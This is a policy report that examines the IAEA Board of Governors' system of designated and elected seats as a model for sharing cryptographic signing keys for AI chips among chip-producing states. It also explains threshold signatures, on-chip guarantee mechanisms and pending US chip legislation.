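# Reserved key shares for chip-producing states: the IAEA Board of Governors as a model

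## The IAEA Board and shared control of AI chips: the basics

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental organisation that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of its decisions. The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, reserves some Board seats for the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the wider membership elects the rest.

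Some researchers want governments to control advanced AI chips jointly. They would build chips that run only with a valid cryptographic signature, and divide the power to sign among several states. Such a scheme needs a rule for who holds that power. The IAEA Board of Governors has used one for nearly seventy years. It reserves some seats for the states that lead in nuclear technology, and other states compete for the rest. Whether this rule suits chips depends on how the Board works, how chips are made and what a divided signing key can do.

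### The Agency and its Board

The Agency grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the idea quietly, twelve states negotiated a draft statute in Washington in early 1956, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the Board, ranks the Board's composition among the most controversial questions of the drafting and of the decades since.

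Every member state sits in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each state one vote. The Conference elects part of the Board, approves the budget or sends it back, admits new members on the Board's recommendation and confirms the Board's appointment of the Director General. On most other matters it can only discuss and recommend.

The Board meets whenever it chooses and carries out the Agency's functions under the IAEA Statute. It approves nuclear projects for which members seek help, decides how to use material that members hand over, and directs the Director General and the staff. Its most serious power concerns safeguards, the inspections and accounting the Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. When the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it can report that state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran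 in 2006.

Each Board member has one vote, regardless of its size or how it got its seat. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs a two-thirds majority. A quorum is two-thirds of the whole Board, or 24 members. An advanced nuclear state therefore gets a seat but cannot veto decisions.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, together with its attached memory. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, first design the chip in software, laying out billions of transistors and producing a set of patterns, one for each layer. Nvidia owns no factory for its leading processors, so it sends the patterns to a foundry, a firm that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for most of the world's leading AI chips.

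In a chip factory, a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, passes through hundreds of steps over several months. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film, and other machines etch material away or deposit more of it. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds lithography machines that use it. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes much of the equipment for coating and etching.

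Without high-bandwidth memory, a processor would sit idle much of the time because data would reach it too slowly. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking memory chips and running connections vertically through the stack, which they place within millimetres of the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the packaging stage, the processor and its memory stacks are mounted on a common base with far denser wiring than a circuit board could carry. TSMC does much of this work too. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can limit output just as a shortage of wafers can.

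A chip designed in the United States may use Korean memory and be made in a Taiwanese factory with Dutch machines. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that no state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. They suggest that governments might even spread the chain out on purpose, so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone.

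### Chips that check for a signature

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function on a chip that lets someone check or enforce rules about how the chip is used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought the idea into the debate on export controls. It argued that these controls work only when they are very broad, which hurts American firms, and proposed on-chip security features as a complement. Similar functions already exist in ordinary products. A later CNAS paper (2024) pointed to the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and to Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

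The usual tool is a digital signature. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a file, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits that file and no other. If the manufacturer stores the public key on the chip, the chip can run this check on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and stop if the check fails. Nvidia's data-centre processors already run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

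*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its design, flexHEG, adds a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that can read everything passing between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secret keys, and it can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the chip. The guarantee processor can report on what the chip has done, for example that a training run stayed under some amount of computation, without disclosing the details. It can also enforce rules, and which rules it enforces depends on the signature.

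Signers control chips through two kinds of signed file, firmware and operating licences. New firmware changes the rules for every chip that installs it. An operating licence permits one particular device to run, so withholding it stops only that device. Both can expire. In the flexHEG design, a chip might need new firmware every three months, and without it the guarantee processor would block the chip from working. Expiry therefore lets the signers stop chips by not signing new files.

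Petrie and colleagues call their plan technically ambitious and expect that it could take several years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems. Even perfect engineering would leave some limits. For example, a chip used to search software for weaknesses could not detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

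The factory is another weak point because Aarne and Petrie would have the signers' public keys loaded into the guarantee processor during assembly, when a dishonest assembler could load a different key. They would station inspectors on site, perhaps one for each major bloc, and test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, the chance that they test at least one device from a batch of 1,000 doctored ones is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

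### Splitting the key

A single private key gives its holder sole control of every chip that accepts its signatures. Cryptographers can instead divide the key among five holders, for example, so that signing requires any three of them. The standard method goes back to a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979, and it relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Take the secret number 7 and hide it in the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x², where the 2 and the 1 in front of x² are random choices. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0. Each of the five holders receives the height at one other point:

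| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key share | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Any three holders can recover the curve and therefore the secret, 7. Holders 2, 3 and 4, for instance, multiply their shares by 6, −8 and 3 and add the results: 90 − 176 + 93 = 7. Holders 1 and 2 can't recover it alone, because for every possible secret, some parabola passes through their two points and that secret. Real systems do the sums modulo a very large prime number, which removes the small hints that whole numbers would leak.

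If the holders pooled their shares to rebuild the key, whoever ran the computer would briefly have the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. In one common family, the main part of a signature is r + c·x, where x is the private key, r is a random number used only once and c is a number that depends on the file. Because the formula only multiplies and adds, each holder can compute a partial result from its own share and apply the same kind of weights used to rebuild a key (r is shared out in the same way). The partial results add up to an ordinary signature, and no machine ever holds x. The holders can also generate the key jointly at the outset and later issue new shares of the same key, which is called resharing. None of this affects the chips, because the public key they store does not change.

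The threshold is the number of shares that must combine to produce a signature. With n shares and a threshold of k, blocking a signature takes n − k + 1 refusals, or three in a three-of-five scheme. Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block alone, but that is one too few, because the other states would still have the k votes they need.

A simpler design gives each signer a separate key, and the chip stores all the public keys and counts valid signatures. Aarne and Petrie describe their basic arrangement this way. The chip can then identify who signed and require a particular state's signature. However, replacing a signer means changing the public keys stored on every chip, which a split key avoids.

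### Proposals for keys in several hands

The papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) contain the fullest proposals for joint control. The first sketch, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), already aimed at multilateral control over frontier AI. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that an update take effect only after enough parties from a predetermined list have authorised it. Petrie and colleagues do not specify the parties, who could range from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states".

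In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small set of approvers, each a major state or a bloc, must all sign every change to the rules. This gives each approver a veto, which protects against abuse but also means that the rules can never be stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. To keep a lone hold-out from shutting down the world's chips, Aarne and Petrie let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current rules. But if an extension needs only a few signatures, an approver could sign strict new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

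Their alternative is a k-of-n vote in which some states would have more votes than others and a large company might perhaps have one. They doubt that a major state would accept this unless it could block changes alone. Otherwise its rivals could combine to pass, say, a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by that state. Smaller states might act together as one approver, which would give them some reason to join. For operating licences, a signature from any one of the major states could be enough to keep a device running, so it would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign.

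Other proposals use the IAEA as an institutional model but include little about keys. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*. In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed that UN members work towards an institution to set standards and help with verification. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA. More than 30 countries backed the joint declaration, though Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes its request more cautiously, as building on existing UN mechanisms and exploring whether a new institution is needed.

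*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer to combining the two ideas. Chips would automatically log their use, as nuclear plants keep operating records for the IAEA, and serious violations would go to an enforcement body modelled on the Board. States could respond with export controls or cut the violator off from shared computing power. The body would judge evidence from the chips but would not hold keys to them.

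*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists common criticisms of the IAEA comparison: the Agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the large role of private companies, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the Agency also started small. Its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. Most of this debate concerns inspection and enforcement, so the Agency's way of choosing its decision-makers could be worth copying even if the critics are right about the rest.

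None of these proposals appears to reserve key shares for chip-producing states the way the IAEA reserves Board seats. Aarne and Petrie come closest. They would ideally include every state that can make AI chips in an agreement, and they expect the approvers to be states with bargaining power, but they do not propose a test of technical rank or a procedure for applying one. The comparison with the Board is therefore this report's own, and no government or institute is known to support it.

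### Chip makers and legislators in late 2026

Control over AI chips lies with companies and with national governments acting separately. The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

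The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits of the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a customer who can predict an inspection can move the evidence first. As reported, the bill gives foreign governments no say and does not require a foreign signature for any chip.

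Industry resisted even the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review. It rests on Foster's word, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, firms that rent out AI computing, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for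 US government audits.

Tracking went from "potentially infeasible" to something Nvidia would impose on its own customers in about eight months. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants stronger hardware controls. But a chip that reports its location to one government is far easier to build, and to agree on, than a chip that stops working unless several governments sign.

### Why producers might claim a place, and why others might object

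Chip-producing states could base a claim to reserved shares on supply, expertise or contribution. Supply is the strongest ground, because a joint key governs only chips built to require it. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave even a binding agreement by making unrestricted ones again, so an arrangement that offers producers too little may lose them. Expertise counts for less, because a state whose engineers design processors is well placed to spot a hidden flaw in a firmware update but could give that advice without holding a share. Contribution lies between the two. Producers would have to open their factories to foreign inspectors and their designs to foreign reviewers, and might fairly want something in return. Belgium argued much the same in 1956, when its colony in the Congo made it a leading source of uranium. Its delegate claimed Board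 seats as a right for the producers of source material, "without whom there would be no Agency".

Other states objected to this argument in 1956. Mayhew records Burma's warning of a "monopoly" on the Board and Denmark's of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries dominating the Board would create a colonial situation for the atomic age. States that only buy chips could raise the same objections, and another that comes from the technology. A producer can already refuse to sell, but with a reserved share it could also help to withhold the signature that keeps chips running after the sale, or favour rules that suit its own industry. The producers' power to leave also weakens their claim, since a state that can go back to making unrestricted chips has less need of a share's protection than one that cannot. Egypt made a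 more practical objection in 1956, that countries claiming a seat for their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

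## How the IAEA fills its reserved seats each year

Article VI of the IAEA Statute does not require a state to prove that it is advanced in atomic energy technology to hold a reserved seat. Each June the Board names the states that will hold these seats, without giving reasons. Each September the General Conference elects states to fill vacancies among the other seats.

### Three routes to a seat

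The Board first designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide, including the production of source material, the uranium and thorium from which nuclear fuel is made. It then considers eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member there. A state can therefore hold a reserved seat by leading its own area, even if it is far behind the world's leaders.

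The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Twenty of their seats follow fixed quotas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. States from the Middle East and South Asia or from South East Asia and the Pacific can compete for either of the last two seats. The Far East can also compete for one of them, and Africa for the other.

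North America has no elected seats. It has never needed any because its only members, the United States and Canada, both hold designated seats. If Canada dropped out of the top ten, it would have no other way onto the Board.

Article VI fixes the number of elected seats but not the number of designated ones. The Board has thirteen designated members because its ten leaders come from five of the eight areas, and each of the other three areas gets one seat. If the Board decided that Brazil had overtaken the least advanced of the ten, say a Western European state, Latin America would no longer need a separate seat and the Board would shrink from 35 members to 34. If the ten came from only four areas, the Board would grow to 36. Drafters who copied this wording for key shares would get a total that changed with the ranking, and would have to decide each time whether to change the threshold too.

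### The calendar and the terms of office

The Board must make its designations at least sixty days before the General Conference opens. The 2026 Conference ran from 14 to 18 September, so the deadline was 16 July, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The Board acted more than a month earlier, at its meeting of 8 to 12 June. The European Union took note of the decision on the day it was made but objected to Russia's place, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026). On 17 September the General Conference elected eleven states to the Board, as Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) reports, and the new Board was due to choose its officers on 21 September.

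A state that the Board leaves out in June has until September to campaign for an elected seat.

New members take their seats when the Conference closes. Designated members serve for one year and elected members for two. The elected terms overlap, so the Conference fills only eleven of the 22 elected seats each September. The outgoing Board that makes the designations in June therefore includes eleven elected states that will stay on for another year, as well as all thirteen designated members, whose own seats are up for renewal.

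The Board designates states for one-year terms and may designate the same state every year without limit. Elected members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected "in the same category" for the following term. Twelve of the thirteen states that the Board designated for 2024–25 returned for 2025–26.

Mayhew recounts that during a review of Article VI in 1969, the United States described the holders of designated seats as "de facto permanent members". In 1977 the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries, complained that no other international organisation barred immediate re-election and that the bar put elected members at a disadvantage to designated ones. Pakistan calculated that countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited an average of more than nine years between turns on the Board, compared with less than six in the other areas. The United States and Canada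 opposed lifting the bar.

Compulsory rotation prevents a few large states from holding their area's quota permanently, which matters because 182 members now compete for the Agency's 35 seats. However, two of the members that defended it in 1977 did not have to rotate themselves.

### What a seat is worth in a vote

Each member has one vote, so if all 35 take part, an ordinary resolution needs 18 votes and the budget needs 24. The thirteen designated members would need five elected members to pass a resolution and eleven to pass a budget. Twelve votes against are enough to block a budget, so the thirteen could block one together, but the ten leaders could not do so alone.

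The Board can also decide, by a simple majority, that other questions need a two-thirds majority. It can do this without amending the Statute, which would take a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all member states.

The majority is counted among members "present and voting", and under the usual practice of UN bodies a state that abstains does not count as voting. Abstentions can therefore greatly reduce the number of votes needed. In June 2026 the Board passed a US-backed resolution that ordered Iran to declare its remaining stocks of enriched uranium and let inspectors verify them, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). The official text, IAEA (2026), records 21 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions. With 24 votes cast, 13 in favour would have been enough. The three opponents could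 not veto the resolution, whatever kind of seat they held, as any of the five permanent members could have done in the UN Security Council.

### The 2025–26 Board, worked out

After the September 2025 election, IAEA (2025) published a single alphabetical list of all 35 Board members. The General Conference had just elected eleven of them: Belgium, Chile, Jordan, Lithuania, Niger, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia and Togo. Another eleven were halfway through terms that began in 2024: Argentina, Colombia, Egypt, Georgia, Ghana, Italy, Luxembourg, Morocco, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela. The remaining thirteen were the designated members. The table sorts them by area and adds the elected members for the following year.

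| Area | Designated, 2025–26 | Elected members, 2025–26 | Elected members, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none | none |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
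| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia, Lithuania, Romania | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Niger, Togo | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines | Philippines |
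| Total | 13 | 22 | 22 |

Under Article VI, an area gets a seat of its own only if it has none of the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and that seat goes to a single state. So wherever the Board designated two or more states from one area, all of them must be among the ten. This identifies eight of the ten: Canada, the United States, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, China and Japan.

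The remaining designated states are Australia, Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa. Each is the only designated state in its area, and together they fill the last two places in the ten and the three area seats. Russia clearly belongs in the ten because it exports reactors and runs every stage of the fuel cycle. India is the most likely candidate for the tenth place, since it builds power reactors to its own designs and reprocesses their spent fuel. In that case, Brazil represents Latin America, South Africa represents Africa, and Australia represents South East Asia and the Pacific. Australia has never had a nuclear power station, but it mines a great deal of uranium, which Article VI counts, and it has few nuclear competitors in its area.

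The General Conference elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden for 2026–27 to replace the eleven states whose terms had ended (Kommersant, *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*, 2026). Africa dropped from five elected members to four because it lost its floating seat, and South East Asia and the Pacific went from one to two. The group of thirteen designated members must also have changed, because Brazil moved from a designated seat to an elected one.

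### A list without a ranking

The General Conference fills the elected seats by public vote, but outsiders have to infer how the Board fills the designated seats. Article VI does not define "advanced", list the evidence to consider or explain how to compare a state that mines uranium with one that builds reactors. The Board publishes no ranking. It sends the General Conference a single alphabetical list of names, which does not show which states are among the ten most advanced and which represent an area.

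The 1957 notice on the first Board was more open than later ones. It named Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the most advanced states, when five seats were reserved for that group, and Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa as the leaders of areas that had none of the five. Mayhew finds that no later notice made this distinction.

In 1995 a group of member states discussed adopting criteria for designating members but could not agree on any. Its chair reported, in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), that the practice of designating members "in alphabetical order" was satisfactory and should continue for the time being. The Board evidently uses alphabetical order only to list the members it has already chosen, since Australia's seat does not depend on its place in the alphabet. The states in the group were accepting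 a list that nobody had to justify.

Publishing the designated members without ranking them has advantages for diplomats, because no government has to hear that it ranks eleventh or defend its claim to be tenth. But a state that believes it has overtaken a designated member has no ranking to dispute, and outsiders cannot tell whether a judgement was technical or political. If the holders of a chip signing key published their shares in the same way, a state could not find out whether it held its share as one of the world's leading producers or as the leader of its region.

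Article VI names the areas but does not list the states in each. As of September 2026, Mayhew counts twelve member states that belong to no area and therefore cannot sit on the Board.

### Taking turns

An unranked list also lets states take turns. IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024), the notice of designations for 2024–25, included Belgium. IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) listed the Netherlands instead. France, Germany and the United Kingdom appeared in both years.

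Belgium stayed on the Board because the General Conference elected it in September 2025 to one of Western Europe's four quota seats, which it can hold until 2027. The ranking of the Belgian and Dutch nuclear industries can hardly have reversed in a year. Belgium has long had more power reactors, while the Netherlands has a large plant that enriches uranium for reactors abroad, so either could plausibly claim to be ahead. Two years are little evidence for a fixed rota, but the fourth Western European designated seat has certainly moved between countries. Italy held a designated seat in 1973 but an elected one on the 2025–26 Board.

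Argentina and Brazil show a clearer pattern of trading designated and elected seats. Mayhew's tables of early Boards show Brazil with a designated seat and Argentina with an elected one in 1957, the reverse in 1963, and Brazil with the designated seat again in 1973. More recently, the Board designated Brazil for 2024–25 and 2025–26, while Argentina served an elected term for the same two years. In September 2026 Argentina's term ended and the Conference elected Brazil. Latin America must always have at least one designated member, so another state, almost certainly Argentina, must have taken Brazil's designated seat.

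Argentina and Brazil can exchange seats because the bar on consecutive terms applies only "in the same category." Argentina could not have won a second elected term in a row, but the bar does not stop it from moving to a designated seat, or Brazil from moving the other way. If they swap every two years, both can sit on the Board permanently.

This leaves fewer seats for other Latin American states, because one of the area's five elected seats always goes to Argentina or Brazil. The 1995 report counted twenty members in the area, so by that count eighteen states would share the other four seats.

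The alternation between Argentina and Brazil is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Article VI, under which the Board should designate the most advanced member in the area. The more advanced of the two does not change every few years. A 1989 expert paper, which Belgium circulated to the 1995 group, supports a more charitable reading. It proposed scoring states on their nuclear achievements and treating those with nearly equal scores as equals. If Argentina and Brazil are equals in that sense, the Board can alternate between them without misjudging either. But the Board publishes no scores, so outsiders cannot check whether they are.

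Delegates treat the floating seats in much the same way. Tables attached to the 1995 report list 4⅓ elected seats for Africa, 2⅔ for the Middle East and South Asia, 1⅔ for South East Asia and the Pacific, and 1⅓ for the Far East. These fractions make sense only if each eligible area holds a given floating seat a third of the time.

An unwritten rota lasts only as long as the voters respect it. In 1961 South Africa told the Board that the states that drafted the Statute in Washington had reached an understanding that two of the original Board's three floating seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. The understanding was unwritten, and not every government considered itself bound by it. At the first election, in 1957, Latin America got its two seats, but Turkey won the third over Morocco, a candidate from Africa and the Middle East. The South African delegate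 said the result was "a psychological situation of mistrust".

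## Deciding what counts as "most advanced"

The Board publishes no ranking of states. Between 1955 and 1997, governments proposed ranking them by their gifts to the Agency, uranium output, power reactors, nuclear weapons, money, patents and treaty memberships, but none of these proposals produced an agreed definition of "most advanced".

### From contributions to know-how

The United States at first wanted the states that contributed most to the Agency to hold most of the seats on its Board. According to Mayhew, the American draft of August 1955 provided for sixteen seats: five for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other leading producers and contributors of nuclear material, and six for members chosen by the General Conference. This suited the Agency Eisenhower had described, which would collect nuclear material from the states that had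 it and pass it on for peaceful use.

Contributions are easy to check once an organisation has accounts. In 1955 the planned IAEA had none, so the choice of the first Board would have depended on promises. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Most of the hostility was directed at the second group of five, the producers. Burma's and Denmark's objections, Egypt's demand for proof and Belgium's claim of right all concerned this group.

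The Statute of 1957 was a compromise that allocated most of the reserved seats by technical advancement, worldwide and by area. Three others formed a separate category, two for "other producers of source materials" and one for a supplier of technical assistance. The drafters avoided arguments over who counted as a producer by naming the four eligible states: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. No state could hold a seat in this category two years in a row. The Philippines had moved to delete the category and let the General Conference fill the seats, but did not press for a vote.

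That category has since disappeared. The producers' claim now rests only on the main rule's mention of source material. Article VI names no activity except producing source material, and it does not mention reactors.

### The appeal of a single number

By 1969 the Congo was independent, and Belgium argued for a different measure in the committee then reviewing Article VI. It wanted to count a country's installed nuclear capacity, meaning the power its reactors can deliver at full output, together with its ability to make and process nuclear fuel. Mayhew describes a Belgian plan with three kinds of seat, one based on capacity, one on fuel-cycle activity and one on "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". The third would have let in almost any state with a serious research programme, which weakened the more precise limits set by the other two.

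Pakistan proposed the simplest test. It said that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only states with nuclear weapons could claim them. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, also wanted to reserve four seats for nuclear-weapon states, excluding China. Identifying which states have tested a bomb takes no expert judgment. But the test would have rewarded states for acquiring the weapons that the Agency tries to keep others from getting, and Pakistan's plan found little support.

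Spain worked out the most complete single-number rule in June 1982. IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1983) reprints the text. The Board would designate, in each area, the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, using information that the Agency had verified. Spain reduced the eight areas to seven by joining South East Asia and the Pacific to the Far East. It also capped the number of designated members from each area:

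maximum = 1 + (number of members in the area ÷ an agreed factor of at least 4)

Fractions of a half or more would round up. The General Conference would then elect other members in proportion to the number of remaining states in each area. Spain calculated that 20 states would probably qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 in 1987, as more countries brought reactors into service. With a factor of four there would be 23 elected seats in both years, so the Board would have grown from 34 members to 43 in 1983 and 46 in 1987.

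Ranking states by generating capacity alone would have left Africa with designated seats and no state qualified to fill them. Egypt counted 26 African members in 1983, so under the formula the area could have had up to 1 + 26 ÷ 4 = 7.5, or eight, designated seats. But no African state had a working power reactor that year. South Africa's first began supplying electricity in 1984. Australia would have fared no better under such a ranking, since it had uranium but no nuclear power stations, and Spain had placed it in the same area as Japan.

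Spain, which had power reactors and would have gained from a test that counted them, was open about its own interest. It told the Board that several Western European states were about equally advanced and that there were too few designated seats for them all. Mayhew writes that developing countries largely ignored the proposal because they wanted more elected seats, which they had been asking for since 1977. Zambia's delegate regretted that a simple matter of correcting an imbalance had turned into "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole".

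Later versions of Spain's plan solved the problem of the empty places by giving each area a fixed number of designated seats, including two for Africa. The measurement then determined only which states in each area got those seats.

### Six ways to share out the seats

In 1988 a working group under a Brazilian chair met nine times to look for a fair basis for the whole Board. It worked through six ways of dividing seats among the areas:

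- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the development of nuclear power
- nuclear research capability
- production of source material
- assessed contributions to the Agency's budget

Two of these had already caused disputes. In 1977 the United States argued that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography when members shared out seats. Bangladesh replied that the Americans had defined equitable geographical distribution in terms of technical knowledge. Niger used the technical argument against the American position, saying it would be absurd if Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, which included the principal producers of uranium, could not make themselves heard on the Board.

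The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'". Africa again shows why. It had 26 of the 111 members in 1983, so it would have had eight seats on a Board of 35 if seats had been allocated by number of states. It would have had practically none if they had been allocated by generating capacity, because even after South Africa completed its two reactors the continent had less than one per cent of the world's total. It would have done well again if they had been allocated by uranium production, since Niger, Namibia, South Africa and Gabon all mined uranium on a large scale. Each factor measures something real, but the choice of factor determines which area gains the most seats.

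This finding concerns shares for whole areas, which are harder to decide than which states lead, because an area's claim rests on its population and number of member states as well as its reactors. Naming the ten most advanced nuclear states can be done without counting people or members, but it still means choosing between reactors, research and uranium as measures.

The working group proposed no new rule, and its one practical result was to open two of the Board's committees to states not on the Board. On 23 September 1988 the General Conference asked the Board to set up another group. The resolution, IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988), specified that this should have "no financial implications".

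### What the candidates wanted measured

In November 1993 the Agency's Director General invited every member state to comment in writing on the Board's membership. IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994) collects the 24 replies that had arrived by the following July. Chile called the designation criteria "vague" and said they lacked transparency. South Korea and Mexico also asked for clearer criteria, and South Africa wanted more openness about the qualifications for what it called "permanent membership".

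The replies follow national interest closely. South Korea, which had developed a large reactor industry, suggested ranking states by their ability to design, build and run nuclear power plants, and by their fuel cycle. Ukraine asked the Board to consider nuclear power development and pointed out that its fourteen reactors put it second among the former Soviet republics in nuclear electricity. India listed fuel-cycle expertise, the number of nuclear installations and the size of the scientific workforce, and thought that population and national income should also count towards Board membership. It did not mention the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which it has never joined. Egypt proposed counting accession to the treaty, along with a state's political role in its region.

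The states that already held designated seats were more relaxed. France defended the existing test of advancement, coupled with support for the Agency's aims. Britain wrote that members should be "committed to encouraging the development of nuclear energy technology" and cited Article VI for this, although the Article's criterion is advancement, not commitment. The Philippines wanted no criterion. It called designation an "outmoded and undemocratic practice" and proposed that the General Conference elect the entire Board.

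The suggested criteria can still be sensible ones, as reactor design is, even though South Korea proposed it. But a government can usually work out in advance how it will score on a criterion, so a debate about definitions quickly becomes a debate about which countries qualify. By 1995 some delegations were naming countries openly. The IAEA report of that year records a suggestion, supported by five delegations, to raise the number of worldwide leaders from ten to twelve, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would take the two new seats.

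### Marks out of seven

The group that discussed this suggestion in 1995 also had two papers on criteria. The Philippines, although it wanted to abolish the system, sent one by Carlito Aleta, the head of its nuclear research institute. Aleta ruled out nuclear weapons as evidence of advancement because the Agency is concerned with peaceful uses. He then listed ten criteria for a country's nuclear infrastructure and three for its record as a member. A working final store for high-level radioactive waste would score highly, though no country had one. Other indicators adjusted for size, such as nuclear medicine centres per million people or nuclear gauges per industrial firm, so a small country with good hospitals could do well. Aleta also thought that a country breaching its nuclear agreements should not count as advanced, regardless of its technical ability.

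Belgium circulated the other paper, the 1989 scoring scheme whose treatment of near-ties might justify the rota between Argentina and Brazil. Its three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, built on a 1977 assessment in which three other specialists had marked states on their nuclear performance. They also took account of suggestions from countries competing for designation.

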